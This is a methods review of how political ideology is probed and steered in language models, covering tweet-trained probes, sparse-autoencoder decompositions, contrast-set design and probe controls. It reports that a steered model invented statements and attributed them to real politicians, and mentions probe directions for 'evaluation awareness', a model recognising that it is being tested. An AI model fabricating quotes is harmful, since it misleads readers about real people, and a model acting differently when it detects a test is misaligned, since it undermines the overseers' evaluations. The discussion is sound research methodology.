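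The small difference between 0.945 and 0.935 shows only that the probe has not memorised individual tweets, so it doesn't address this problem. The close similarity between directions from different folds, with cosines near or above 0.90 from layer 14 onward, doesn't address it either. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their tweets, and an author's favourite phrases are as stable across folds as the author's ideology.

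### Why the early layers look empty

The cross-validated AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, rose from 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13, and passed 0.92 at layer 14. Tam suggests that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface lexical cues and that an abstract political representation forms later. If so, vocabulary might be a weak clue to party, since the layers closest to the words have the lowest AUC.

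But the probe's score at the early layers doesn't measure how well vocabulary predicts party, because the probe uses only the activation at the last token. In those layers, that activation depends on little besides the last token itself. If a tweet accuses the Biden administration of creating a humanitarian crisis at the border, almost none of that wording affects the probe's input. Many of the tweets end in a shortened web link, and Tam doesn't mention removing links. If they stayed in, the last token of those tweets is a few random letters, and an AUC of 0.53 shows only that random letters don't predict party.

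Attention brings in information from earlier tokens layer by layer, so the AUC would rise with depth even if the model only collected the tweet's words at its end. A probe fit to the average of the layer-0 vectors for all the tokens in a tweet would measure vocabulary better. A baseline that uses word counts would also work, but Tam reports neither.

### Features inside the direction

To find out what the direction consists of, Tam trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation h as a sum of learned vectors:

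h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers that represents one feature, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on a particular text. The vector b, called the decoder bias, is the same for every text. The error e is the part that the sum does not reproduce. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features. Tam first penalised the total strength of the features, but more than 27,000 still fired on the average activation, far too many to interpret. Tam then switched to a design that keeps the 64 strongest features for each text and sets the rest to zero.

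At layer 18, a probe on these 64 strengths had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations, so the features retain most of what separates the parties. Tam examined the ten features with the largest weights in that probe and found that five had recognisable ideological content. Feature 9036 fired on attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly were all Republican. Feature 19268 fired on voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top thirty tweets were all Democratic. The other five were harder to interpret. One fired on angry rhetoric from both sides, and its top thirty tweets were split 16 to 14.

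Tam writes that the clear features read more like political talking points than like word statistics. But talking points come in set phrases, so a list of top tweets is not enough to tell whether a feature responds to the argument or its wording. Democrats also tweet about voting rights more often, so the feature could be responding to the topic.

Feature 9036 raises a further problem because the party that attacks the administration changes with the president, and from 2017 to 2020 it was the Democrats. If the collection has many tweets from those years, a list of thirty Republican tweets suggests that the feature responds to something specific to Republican attacks. If most of the tweets are from 2021 or later, the feature could be responding to attacks on the administration by either party. The date column would show how many tweets come from each period.

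### Steering with the tweet direction

Tam next changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues, in two ways. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With ω̂ for the direction scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

h − (h·ω̂)ω̂

Amplification adds a multiple of ω̂ to the activation. The multiple is positive for Republican and negative for Democratic, and its size is 15% to 30% of the activation's length.

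Steering reversed the model's stance on some prompts. When Tam steered it leftward, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer and more effective way to provide health care. When steered rightward, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the leftward completion cited a study that found benefits for 41 million workers, and the rightward one cited a study that put the cost at $1,200 a year per family.

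All three completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" oppose repeal. The one steered left quotes Harry Reid, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, calling repeal reckless. The one steered right warns of higher costs for people with pre-existing conditions and lists three medical associations that oppose repeal. The completion after ablation predicts a public health crisis. The steered versions differ only in whom they cite and how they argue, which Tam calls register shifting. Steering at the same strength reversed the stance on the minimum wage, but here it changed only the style.

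The completions about packing the Supreme Court are even stranger. Adding justices is mainly a Democratic proposal, but in the leftward completion Barack Obama calls it a "grave threat" to democracy. The rightward completion first calls it a power grab by Trump, then explains that a law setting the number of justices at 13 would be constitutional. The leftward push produced a Democratic name but not the more Democratic stance. If a direction for ideology could produce only one of the two, it should have produced the stance.

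Tam's third pattern is that the steered model invented statements and attributed them to real people and organisations, usually ones that suited the side it was steered toward. For example, the Medicare completion attributed a specific estimate of a tax increase to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam infers that the direction includes knowledge of who says what and for which side. This fits the tweets, which are full of names, but such knowledge need not involve ideology.

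Steering also affected some prompts with no political content. When asked for good places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered leftward, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered rightward. Completions about which car to buy or which energy source to use at home changed little, which Tam takes as a sign that the direction acts selectively on culturally loaded subjects.

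These completions are examples, and Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed each pattern. They make it plausible that the direction contains some political positions along with names, places and ways of speaking, in unknown proportions.

### Splitting a score into its parts

*The Neutral Mask*, Tam's second paper of June 2026, makes the proportions more concrete by splitting a score into its parts. It scores 84 prompts in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has learned only to continue text, while the Instruct model used so far was also trained on human preferences. This further training made the scores vary less. The Instruct model's text was balanced, but its average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero.

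Taking the dot product of ω̂ with both sides of the autoencoder's formula gives a text's score as a sum:

ω̂·h = ω̂·b + z₁(ω̂·d₁) + z₂(ω̂·d₂) + … + ω̂·e

Each feature therefore contributes its strength multiplied by its alignment with the direction. The Instruct model's averages over the 84 prompts are as follows.

| Part of the score | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 | 68% |
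| All features together | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.014 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The decoder bias is the same for every prompt, so two thirds of the average score does not depend on what the prompt is about. *The Neutral Mask* explains the bias as the average congressional tweet's position on the partisan axis, which the autoencoder learned from its training data.

This explanation doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The average of any mixture of tweets must lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, but 0.114 is outside that range. Taken literally, the figures would also mean that the Instruct model's balanced text is more Republican than the average Republican tweet. The most likely explanation is that the overall average was subtracted from the tweet scores but not from the prompt scores. The two party averages are almost symmetrical around zero, as they would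 be after such a subtraction. If the decoder bias is close to that overall average, the comparable score for the prompts is 0.169 − 0.114 = 0.055, which is still on the Republican side but below the Republican average.

Comparing two texts avoids this difficulty, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant. The constant still affects claims that a model "leans Republican" because its score is above zero.

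The part that comes from features is a small difference between two large sums. On each prompt, about 34 features push toward the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push toward the Democratic side, by 0.191, which leaves a net push of 0.041 toward the Republican side. Together these make up the 64 features that the autoencoder allows.

Feature 32143 accounts for 79.4% of that remainder. It was the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts; the exception was a prompt about cooking steak. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover subjects as different as the Afghanistan withdrawal, civil rights and fentanyl, but they share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and citations of sources and statistics. Of twenty top tweets, 18 were Republican. *The Neutral Mask* concludes that the Instruct model's training favours formal, structured answers, and that these score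 as Republican because Republicans happened to use that format more in the tweets.

If this is right, it is a clear case of register affecting a political score, but the 79.4% figure exaggerates the effect. Feature 32143 contributes about 0.033, which is a large share of 0.041 only because the other features nearly cancel each other out. That contribution is 14% of the total Republican push and about 19% of the whole score.

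The five policy features, including 9036 and 19268, contributed nothing in the Instruct model, though they fired occasionally in the base model. *The Neutral Mask* attributes this difference to alignment training. However, the autoencoder sets every feature outside the strongest 64 to zero, so a policy feature may be present but too weak to be counted, especially if a strong format feature takes one of the 64 places. Features 9036 and 19268 were also originally found in the Instruct model, when it read partisan tweets. They are inactive on prompts that take no side, such as "DEI programs in the federal government are", as features for political positions should be.

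### Two alignments for one feature

The papers' numbers for feature 32143 appear to conflict. In the decomposition, its alignment with the direction is 0.027, which multiplied by an average strength of 1.2 gives the contribution of about 0.03. But *The Neutral Mask* also steers with single features, and there its alignment seems to be 0.073.

In that experiment, the paper scales each feature's vector to length 1, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds the result to the activation. The score should then change by α times the alignment. For feature 32143 at α = 6, the score changes by 0.44, so the alignment should be about 0.44/6 = 0.073.

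Part of the gap probably comes from the scaling. The decomposition uses the feature's vector at its original length, and a vector shorter than 1 has a proportionally smaller dot product with ω̂. A length of 0.37 would reduce 0.073 to 0.027. The paper scales the vectors before steering, which suggests that they did not all have length 1 originally.

Another problem appears in the paper's control, which adds ω̂ itself at α = 6. The score should change by exactly 6, because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself, but the reported change is 12. All the reported changes therefore seem to be twice what the stated formula gives. Halving them reduces the alignment of feature 32143 to 0.037, and the length needed to reconcile this with the decomposition becomes 0.74. The original vector's length is needed to confirm that length explains the discrepancy, and the doubling remains unexplained.

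The correction makes the feature's alignment easier to attribute to chance. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers each typically have an alignment of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. An alignment of 0.073 would be almost five times that and hard to attribute to chance. An alignment of 0.037 is a little over twice that, and several hundred of 32,768 random vectors would align at least as strongly. The feature may matter to the score mainly because it fires strongly on nearly every prompt, rather than because the direction has much to do with format.

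### Policy and register in the same direction

The table compares five features using the same steering data. Its last column divides each change by 12 so that the direction's alignment with itself is 1.

| Feature | Label in *The Neutral Mask* | Change in score at α = 6 | Alignment after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Policy: anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| 19268 | Policy: progressive advocacy | −1.28 | −0.11 |
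| 25717 | Register: energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| 9202 | Register: institutional voice | −1.16 | −0.10 |
| 32143 | Register: formal discourse | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Two of the three register features are almost as closely aligned with the direction as the policy features are. The feature for a Democrat's institutional tone moves a text's score nearly as far as the one for progressive advocacy when both are equally active. One of the register labels is doubtful, since energy, taxes and spending are topics, not a tone. Relabelling that feature as a topic would not make the direction a purer measure of stance, because a topic is not a stance either.

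The text that the base model wrote under steering is the best evidence that the policy features have real political content. When steered along feature 9036, the model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke". When steered along 19268, it called them a moral imperative. Neither feature's top tweets were mainly about diversity programmes, so each feature extended its side's attitude to a different issue, as one would expect of ideology. General hostility could also produce "a joke", but the model's advice on cooking a steak stayed helpful under the same steering, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

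The Instruct model gave balanced descriptions of DEI programmes under both pushes. *The Neutral Mask* concludes from this that alignment training cut the connection between partisan features and the model's output. But the same model reversed its stance on Medicare for All when Tam steered it with the whole direction, ω̂. The single features may have been too weak, since feature 9036 moves the score about an eighth as far as an equally long push along ω̂. Or the whole direction may work in this model through something other than these policy features, such as names and register. One test would be to steer the model with ω̂ at α = 0.73, which would change the score by 1.46, as much as feature 9036 does at α = 6. If the model's stance still reversed, weakness could not explain why the policy feature had no effect.

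The DEI completions are evidence that the direction can contain political content, and the decomposition of the Instruct model's 0.169 is evidence that most of a particular score can still come from elsewhere. When two tweets in the same format receive different scores, the constant cancels and the format features largely do too, so the difference is more likely to be political. The format features don't cancel when a chatbot's numbered list is compared with a senator's tweet, so a Republican score for the chatbot may reflect the list format.

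## Writing contrast sets that separate stance from wording

Political tweets differ in vocabulary, tone and format, and those differences tend to go with party. Researchers who write their own texts instead can decide which wording goes with which stance. They can't balance every feature of a sentence, so it helps to know which features most change the political positions in a model's answers.

### How far wording moves a model's answers

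*Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, scoring each answer on a five-point scale. One test changed only the loaded terms. A question about British military aid, for example, referred either to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average, with each answer closer to the side whose terms the question used. The gap was widest for the war in Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and narrowest for immigration (0.28).

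The seven models with public weights gave the two versions answers on opposite sides of the midpoint in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-answer pairs. The three closed models did so in 7.3% and 1.2% of pairs, respectively.

Loaded premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, but part of it may come from a tendency to agree. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated separate statements from each side, such as a claim that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and a claim that immigration depresses wages. If P is the average agreement with one side's statements and A the average agreement with the other's, both from 1 to 5, the reported effect is

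P − (6 − A) = P + A − 6

A model that accepts one side's statements as strongly as it rejects the other's scores zero. A positive score means the model agreed more than it disagreed overall. The open models score 4.29 + 2.47 − 6 = 0.76. The premises may have persuaded the models, but a habit of agreeing with any statement would give the same result. *Framing the Narrative* acknowledges that this comparison can't show a change in policy preference. The test of loaded terms avoids this problem because both versions of a question propose the same policy.

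The third test put a short biography of the user before the question. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" in the biography moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. A single ideological label can matter as much as the wording of the question, which is a good reason to keep such labels out of a contrast set.

Even prompts meant to be neutral can lean to one side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing prompts on six topics. The templated prompts inserted a fixed phrase into sentences such as "What is your opinion on [X]?". For the other set, a language model wrote each prompt in full, using real user prompts as examples. Three other models judged the answers on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. For the prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers averaged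 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts.

Most of that difference comes from a few inserted phrases. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. Information requests with this phrase produced an average of −1.63, on the side of urgent action, compared with −0.39 for the model-written requests. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the total difference between the two methods. On the other four topics, the methods differed by only about 0.1 points.

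Chalkidis did not run real users' prompts through this comparison because there were too few for many combinations of topic and stance. The 0.07 figure therefore hasn't been verified as a measure of the model's neutrality with real users. But the result shows that a single unlucky phrase, repeated across fifty templates, can make a model appear to have a political leaning.

### Reversing the question

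Survey researchers use "acquiescence" to mean a habit of saying yes whatever the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. Researchers usually counter it by asking about the same issue in both directions.

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) pushed models to the left or right by putting a few political questions in the prompt, already answered as a left-winger or right-winger would. They then asked the models about economic and personal freedom. In the original test, "yes" always favoured more freedom. When they rewrote the questions so that "yes" favoured less, most models shifted in the opposite direction from the expected one. The exceptions were the Gemma and GPT-5 models.

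Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included similar questionnaires. More simply, the examples may have changed how likely the models were to say "yes" to any question. An apparent political shift would then change direction when the questions were reversed, but this doesn't explain why most models also shifted further on the reversed questions. Either way, using only the original questions would have given a misleading picture of these models.

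A reversed question must be about the same thing as the original. Bianchi and colleagues wrote opposing versions of their example questions. Some pairs are close to true opposites, such as abolishing the death penalty and keeping it for the worst crimes. But in the climate change pair, one question is about heavy taxes on fossil fuel companies and the other is about putting growth and jobs ahead of immediate climate action, so the two differ in topic and vocabulary as well as polarity.

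Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, kept their reversed items much closer to the original wording. One item is the claim that a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed item swaps "preserve" and "undermine". On a scale from −2 to 2, the Mistral model's average agreement was 1.22, the highest of the eleven models. After they recoded the answers so that agreement with both versions cancelled out, Mistral's average stance was 0.045, close to neutral.

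They also calculated a separate measure of acquiescence, called swing, which was only 0.22 for Mistral. This is hard to reconcile with 1.22. Swing was probably this low because agreeing with the first version was the pro-American answer on some topics and the pro-Chinese answer on others, so averaging across topics cancelled much of the acquiescence too. It is safer to measure agreement on the raw answers, before any recoding.

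Models can also be biased toward answering "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether an action was wise and, in other versions, whether it was unwise or a mistake. Some models usually answered "no" to both. These questions weren't political, but the same bias would make a model look conservative on a questionnaire made up of liberal proposals.

### A contrast set built from a questionnaire

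These studies measured models' answers, but the same features can enter a direction through the texts used to fit it. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) built their contrast set from the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They turned each statement into two opposing prompts, either by rewriting it or with an agreement template. They then collected activations from DeepSeek and Mistral models at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. They used logistic regression to find a direction at each layer, and also combined the five directions into a weighted average.

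Their method of selecting pairs probably increased the differences in wording. To ensure a strong contrast, they kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, had a cosine similarity below 0.15. But a sentence and its direct opposite usually have similar embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words. The filter would therefore tend to remove the closely matched pairs needed to isolate stance and keep pairs that differ in topic and vocabulary.

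The agreement templates can introduce another difference, because a prompt that accepts a statement and one that rejects it differ in the word for agreement as well as in stance. That wording difference cancels out across statements only if accepting the statement is the left-wing response about half the time. Nadeem and colleagues do not report balancing the statements this way or matching the two sides on length or tone.

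The paper uses at most 30 pairs per category, while each activation contains about 4,000 numbers. With so few prompts, logistic regression can separate almost any two groups perfectly, including randomly chosen ones. The classifier's accuracy at each layer helped set that layer's weight in the combined direction. This accuracy is little evidence that a layer represents ideology unless it was measured on prompts left out of the fitting, and the paper does not mention any such prompts.

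They then steered the models and measured political bias by counting keywords. Words such as "equality" and "rights" counted as progressive, and "traditional" and "moral" as conservative. The combined direction cut the social bias score by about 50% but the economic score by less than 5%. The single-layer directions cut the economic score more, by about 30% at layer 16.

A direction that changed only vocabulary could produce the same reductions. The economic list counts "regulation" as left-leaning, so the answer "regulation destroys jobs" would be scored as left-wing. For Urdu, Nadeem and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to judge whether the answer agreed with the statement, and Mistral's economic score fell from 2.5 to 0.0. This is better evidence that the content changed, but a model can score zero because it became balanced, evasive or incoherent.

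### Building a crossed set

The balanced data in the opening worked example varied only one kind of wording. A real crossed set has to balance several at once.

The first step in writing a contrast set is to choose the issues. Liberals tend to support a higher minimum wage, stricter gun laws and public health insurance, all of which involve more government. A direction fitted to these issues alone could therefore represent support for government action rather than liberal ideology. The set also needs issues on which liberals tend to favor less government, such as abortion restrictions and criminal penalties for cannabis.

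For each issue, the researcher lists the terms each side prefers and writes both stances in both vocabularies. Changing only one word isn't enough. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the final word. If political pairs ended in "support" and "oppose", the direction could represent those two words, since each would always appear with the same stance.

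Reversing half the statements pairs each stance with "agree" as often as with "disagree", so the answer word doesn't predict the stance. Negation also needs balancing, because otherwise "not" may appear mainly in the texts that oppose a policy.

The contrast set should use several templates, each with both stances. If "I firmly believe that" introduces only the conservative items, the phrase itself predicts the stance. Even when a template is balanced, the direction may depend on features specific to that template, so it is better to use at least three or four templates.

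Length and register also need to match. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built contrasts between related words such as "bank" and "treasury". They dropped clues that gave the answer away and any pair of clue lists that differed in length by more than two tokens. Only about a quarter of their candidate pairs survived all the filters, so a researcher should write far more political items than the final set requires. But one filter would be risky for a political set. It removed pairs of lists that the model's activations didn't separate well, which could favour the pairs with the most revealing wording.

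If only the conservative texts in a contrast set are angry, the direction may represent anger. To separate stance from register, a contrast set can include moderate and combative versions of both stances. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) does something similar with left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian personas. It describes them with the same template and similar lengths, and writes each one at several levels of intensity.

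Multiple-choice items also need answer letters that are balanced across stances. Assigning A and B at random works well in a large set but can leave a noticeable imbalance in a small one. With 60 items, the correlation between letter and stance will typically be about 0.13, positive or negative. Presenting every item twice, once with each assignment, reduces the correlation to zero.

The names of parties, politicians, campaign groups and partisan news outlets should stay out, along with the words "liberal" and "conservative".

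Finally, people who don't know the intended labels should read every text and say which position it takes. Chalkidis asked two people to do this and measured how well their labels matched the intended ones using Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.97 for the model-written prompts but only 0.69 for the templates. On climate change, the readers thought phrases such as "the severity of" took a side. In *Framing the Narrative*, the researchers reviewed the loaded terms themselves, knowing which side each was supposed to represent.

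Raters should also judge how strongly each text states its position, because a reader can recognise a mild stance as easily as a forceful one. Including raters from both parties would help, since a phrase that sounds neutral to one side may not sound neutral to the other. Researchers should rewrite or remove any paraphrase that changes the stance or its strength.

### Eight cells on the minimum wage

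The invented example below crosses stance with vocabulary and with agreement. The first two statements use terms supporters of a higher minimum wage prefer, and the other two use terms opponents prefer.

| Vocabulary | Statement | Stance if the answer is "agree" | Stance if the answer is "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' | Congress should guarantee workers a higher living wage. | For a raise | Against |
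| Supporters' | Congress should deny workers a higher living wage. | Against | For a raise |
| Opponents' | Congress should impose a higher wage mandate on employers. | For a raise | Against |
| Opponents' | Congress should spare employers a higher wage mandate. | Against | For a raise |

Each statement appears with both answers, which makes eight cells, four for each stance. Every word, including "agree" and "disagree", is equally common in both stances, so a method that averaged word counts would find no difference between them. The model must combine the statement with the answer to tell the stances apart.

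No single pair of cells isolates stance. The table identifies each statement by its main verb and shows what five of the possible pairs compare.

| Pair | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Guarantee", agree; "guarantee", disagree | Statement | Stance and answer |
| "Guarantee", agree; "deny", agree | Vocabulary and answer | Stance and policy proposed |
| "Guarantee", agree; "deny", disagree | Stance and vocabulary | Policy proposed and answer |
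| "Guarantee", agree; "impose", agree | Stance, policy proposed and answer | Vocabulary and tone |
| "Guarantee", agree; "spare", agree | Answer | Stance, policy proposed and vocabulary |

The last pair resembles most natural data, in which supporters and opponents each use their own terms. The fourth pair directly tests whether a direction tracks wording, because a direction that tracks stance should give both items similar scores.

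Averaging across pairs isolates stance. Suppose that supporting a raise adds a vector s to the activation and opposing it subtracts s, while "agree" adds a vector a and "disagree" subtracts it. Subtracting the activation for the answer that opposes the raise from the one for the answer that supports it gives 2s + 2a with "guarantee", where the supporting answer is "agree", and 2s − 2a with "deny", where it is "disagree". The average is 2s, which contains only stance. Repeating this with "impose" and "spare" and averaging again gives both vocabularies equal weight.

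This calculation assumes that the effects of stance and wording are additive. It also requires activations from the answer or later, because the prompt doesn't contain a stance before then. Even at those positions, a model's early layers may not have combined the statement with the answer, so a weak result at one layer doesn't show that the model has no representation of stance.

A researcher who wants to study ordinary statements can use the four sentences without the answers. Vocabulary remains balanced, and so does tone, because each stance has one approving verb ("guarantee" or "spare") and one disapproving verb ("impose" or "deny"). But the verbs now reveal the stance, so the set would need many verbs and sentence structures to keep the direction from depending on a few words.

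In the full version, each issue's eight cells become 16 items with two orders of the answer letters, 32 with moderate and combative registers, and 128 with four templates. Twenty issues would then require 2,560 items. If that is too many to check, the researcher can keep all eight cells for each issue and assign each set of eight to one template and one register. Both stances still appear equally often in each template and register.

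### What balancing costs

Nobody would normally write some of the resulting sentences. Opponents of a higher minimum wage don't say that Congress should "deny workers a higher living wage", and a model may process such a sentence differently from ordinary political text. Chalkidis asked three people to rank prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. Templated prompts received 24.7% of first-place rankings, compared with 39.2% for real prompts and 36.1% for model-written ones. Language models distinguished templates from the other prompts even more consistently, though Chalkidis did not test whether recognising a template changes a model's answers.

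Having a model write the whole set would make it more natural but could tie stance to wording again. Chalkidis told the model to express a stance partly by taking one side's claims for granted or citing sources associated with that side, which makes the prompts realistic but gives each stance its own wording. A model could instead write sentences for each cell of a crossed design, if blind raters check the results.

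Some terms are hard to cross with stance because they contain part of the argument. A writer can call Russia's actions a "special military operation" and still support aid to Ukraine, but a reader might suspect sarcasm. "Unprovoked invasion" states a view about who is to blame, so replacing it changes the sentence's meaning as well as its wording. If raters can't agree on the stance of a crossed sentence, a less loaded term is better.

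As with "death tax", balancing removes the clue that a term such as "living wage" gives about a writer's politics. The researcher can recover it by computing a vocabulary direction from the same activations, as the average difference between the "living wage" items and the "wage mandate" items. The researcher can then report separate scores for stance and vocabulary, or combine them in proportions estimated from real text.

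## Running controls on a fitted direction

Writing a crossed set takes a lot of work, and many researchers start from a direction already fitted to tweets, speeches or names. They can still check several rival explanations with the texts and labels they have. No single check covers every explanation, and some checks that sound strict don't test wording.

### Permuted labels

The easiest check is to shuffle the political labels and repeat the whole analysis. This shows how well the method would do if the labels meant nothing. Even then, the method can do better than guessing, as when Kim and colleagues' best attention head reached 0.15 on shuffled scores.

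The comparison is fair only if the shuffled version goes through every step of the original analysis, including the choice of layer. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how high the chance level can be. The directions in question were for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and the published score was the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5 at any layer. To build a direction with no content, Noël kept each pair of contrasting prompts but chose at random which member counted as positive:

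d = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations for the two members of pair i, and cᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. On the same test prompts, the random directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random directions scored 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format. The same procedure would suit political contrast pairs.

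A direction can pass the shuffled-label check without tracking stance. In the opening 90/10 example, the wording-only direction classifies 88% of items correctly. Shuffling the labels would reduce that to 50%, because it breaks their link to wording as well as their link to stance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They introduced a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can solve this task by recognising words and memorising their labels, but grammatical information doesn't help.

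Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached almost the same accuracy largely by memorising words. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. Political researchers who choose a layer by AUC alone may likewise be choosing the one where words are easiest to recognise.

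A political version could assign each legislator a random party and label all of that legislator's tweets with it. If the probe does well on this task, it can identify authors, and some of its success with real parties may come from doing so. But a probe trained on the real labels may not rely on authorship even though it could, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much of its success is political.

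Shuffling labels among prompts on the same topic can test whether a direction tracks more than topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position. It tested probes on activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, where early positions had more positive labels. Besides giving each position a random label, it shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's share of positives. The probes trained on real labels still had a higher AUC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

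With tweets, a researcher could shuffle party labels within each topic. If 70% of the tweets about the border are Republican, 70% still are after the shuffle, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn to predict party from topic. If a probe trained on the real labels is more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from differences within topics. Shuffling within each author can't control for authorship in the same way, because all of a legislator's tweets have the same label and shuffling them changes nothing.

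A political probe that relies on partisan hashtags would be selective, because the hashtags correlate with the real party labels but not with random ones. For politics, then, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives high selectivity too much weight as a sign that a model genuinely encodes a property.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) also objects to the method itself, rejecting the choice between a probe that has "learned the task" and a representation that encodes it. The paper argues that if a probe can predict a label from activations, the activations contain information about that label. It also proves that a model's representation can't contain more information about a label than the text it came from. On this view, a probe's success with tweets shows that the tweets contain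 information about their writers' party, but which properties of the tweets provide that information remains an open question.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked probes misleadingly. Its method scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, and reports that this measure needs less probe tuning than selectivity.

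### Surface baselines

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative is to measure how much the full activation adds to a deliberately reduced version of it. They call this the gain:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

T is the label, R is the activation, c(R) is the reduced version of the activation, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. When c(R) kept only the word's identity, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than c(R) in just five of eleven languages.

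For political text, a natural surface baseline is a classifier trained on word counts (a bag of words), with the same labels and data split as the probe. It tests whether vocabulary alone could explain the probe's score.

Noël ran a word-feature control on the evaluation-awareness test set. With 725 word features, it separated the 400 prompts with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels and 0.595 for prompt length alone. Telltale words included "choice" and "choices" for the class made up of multiple-choice questions, and "write" and "message" for the class made up of real users' requests. A direction that detected multiple-choice format would have scored well without any link to evaluation awareness.

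If a classifier using only word counts matched the 0.935 of Tam's tweet probe, that score would not be evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The probe might still use ideology, since ideology influences which words people choose. Looking at the tweets that the word-count classifier gets wrong would help. Many of these have wording typical of the other party, like the disagreeing items in the toy example, although some will be greetings or mislabelled tweets.

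A low baseline score can also mislead, because word counts ignore word order and punctuation. Adding word pairs and short character sequences covers some of what they miss. A sentence embedding from another model is a less suitable baseline because it summarises the meaning of a text, including its stance. If it scores high, the label is easy to predict without the model under study, but wording alone may not have been enough.

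### An untrained model

Another baseline uses a model with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the same texts through it and fits the same kind of probe. This model has learned nothing about politics, so any success the probe has must come from the input tokens and the way the architecture mixes them. Hewitt and Liang recommend control tasks as a complement to these random baselines.

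Fitting a probe to the activations of a model with random weights would be a useful check on Kim and colleagues' name prompts. Such a model has stored nothing about Elizabeth Warren, so the probe could use only the tokens in her name. Its score would estimate how much spelling contributes to the original probe's score.

For tweets, beating the untrained model is weak evidence that a direction tracks ideology. Training teaches a model that "border" and "immigration" are related, which helps a probe generalise from one word to the other even if the model represents no political positions. Random weights may also carry little information about earlier words to the last token, so the untrained model's low score could mean only that the probe lacked that information.

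### Splits by author, topic and template

In a grouped split, all the texts from one author, topic or template go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe can't improve its test score by using features it learned from the same group. Kim and colleagues' experiment is automatically grouped by lawmaker, because each lawmaker appears in only one prompt.

Splitting the data by group can replace some control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for how often a character occurs in a word, omits control tasks partly because its training and test sets share no words. Similarly, if no legislator appears in both the training and test data, memorising legislators can't help a probe on the test data, and it would score at chance there if parties were assigned to legislators at random.

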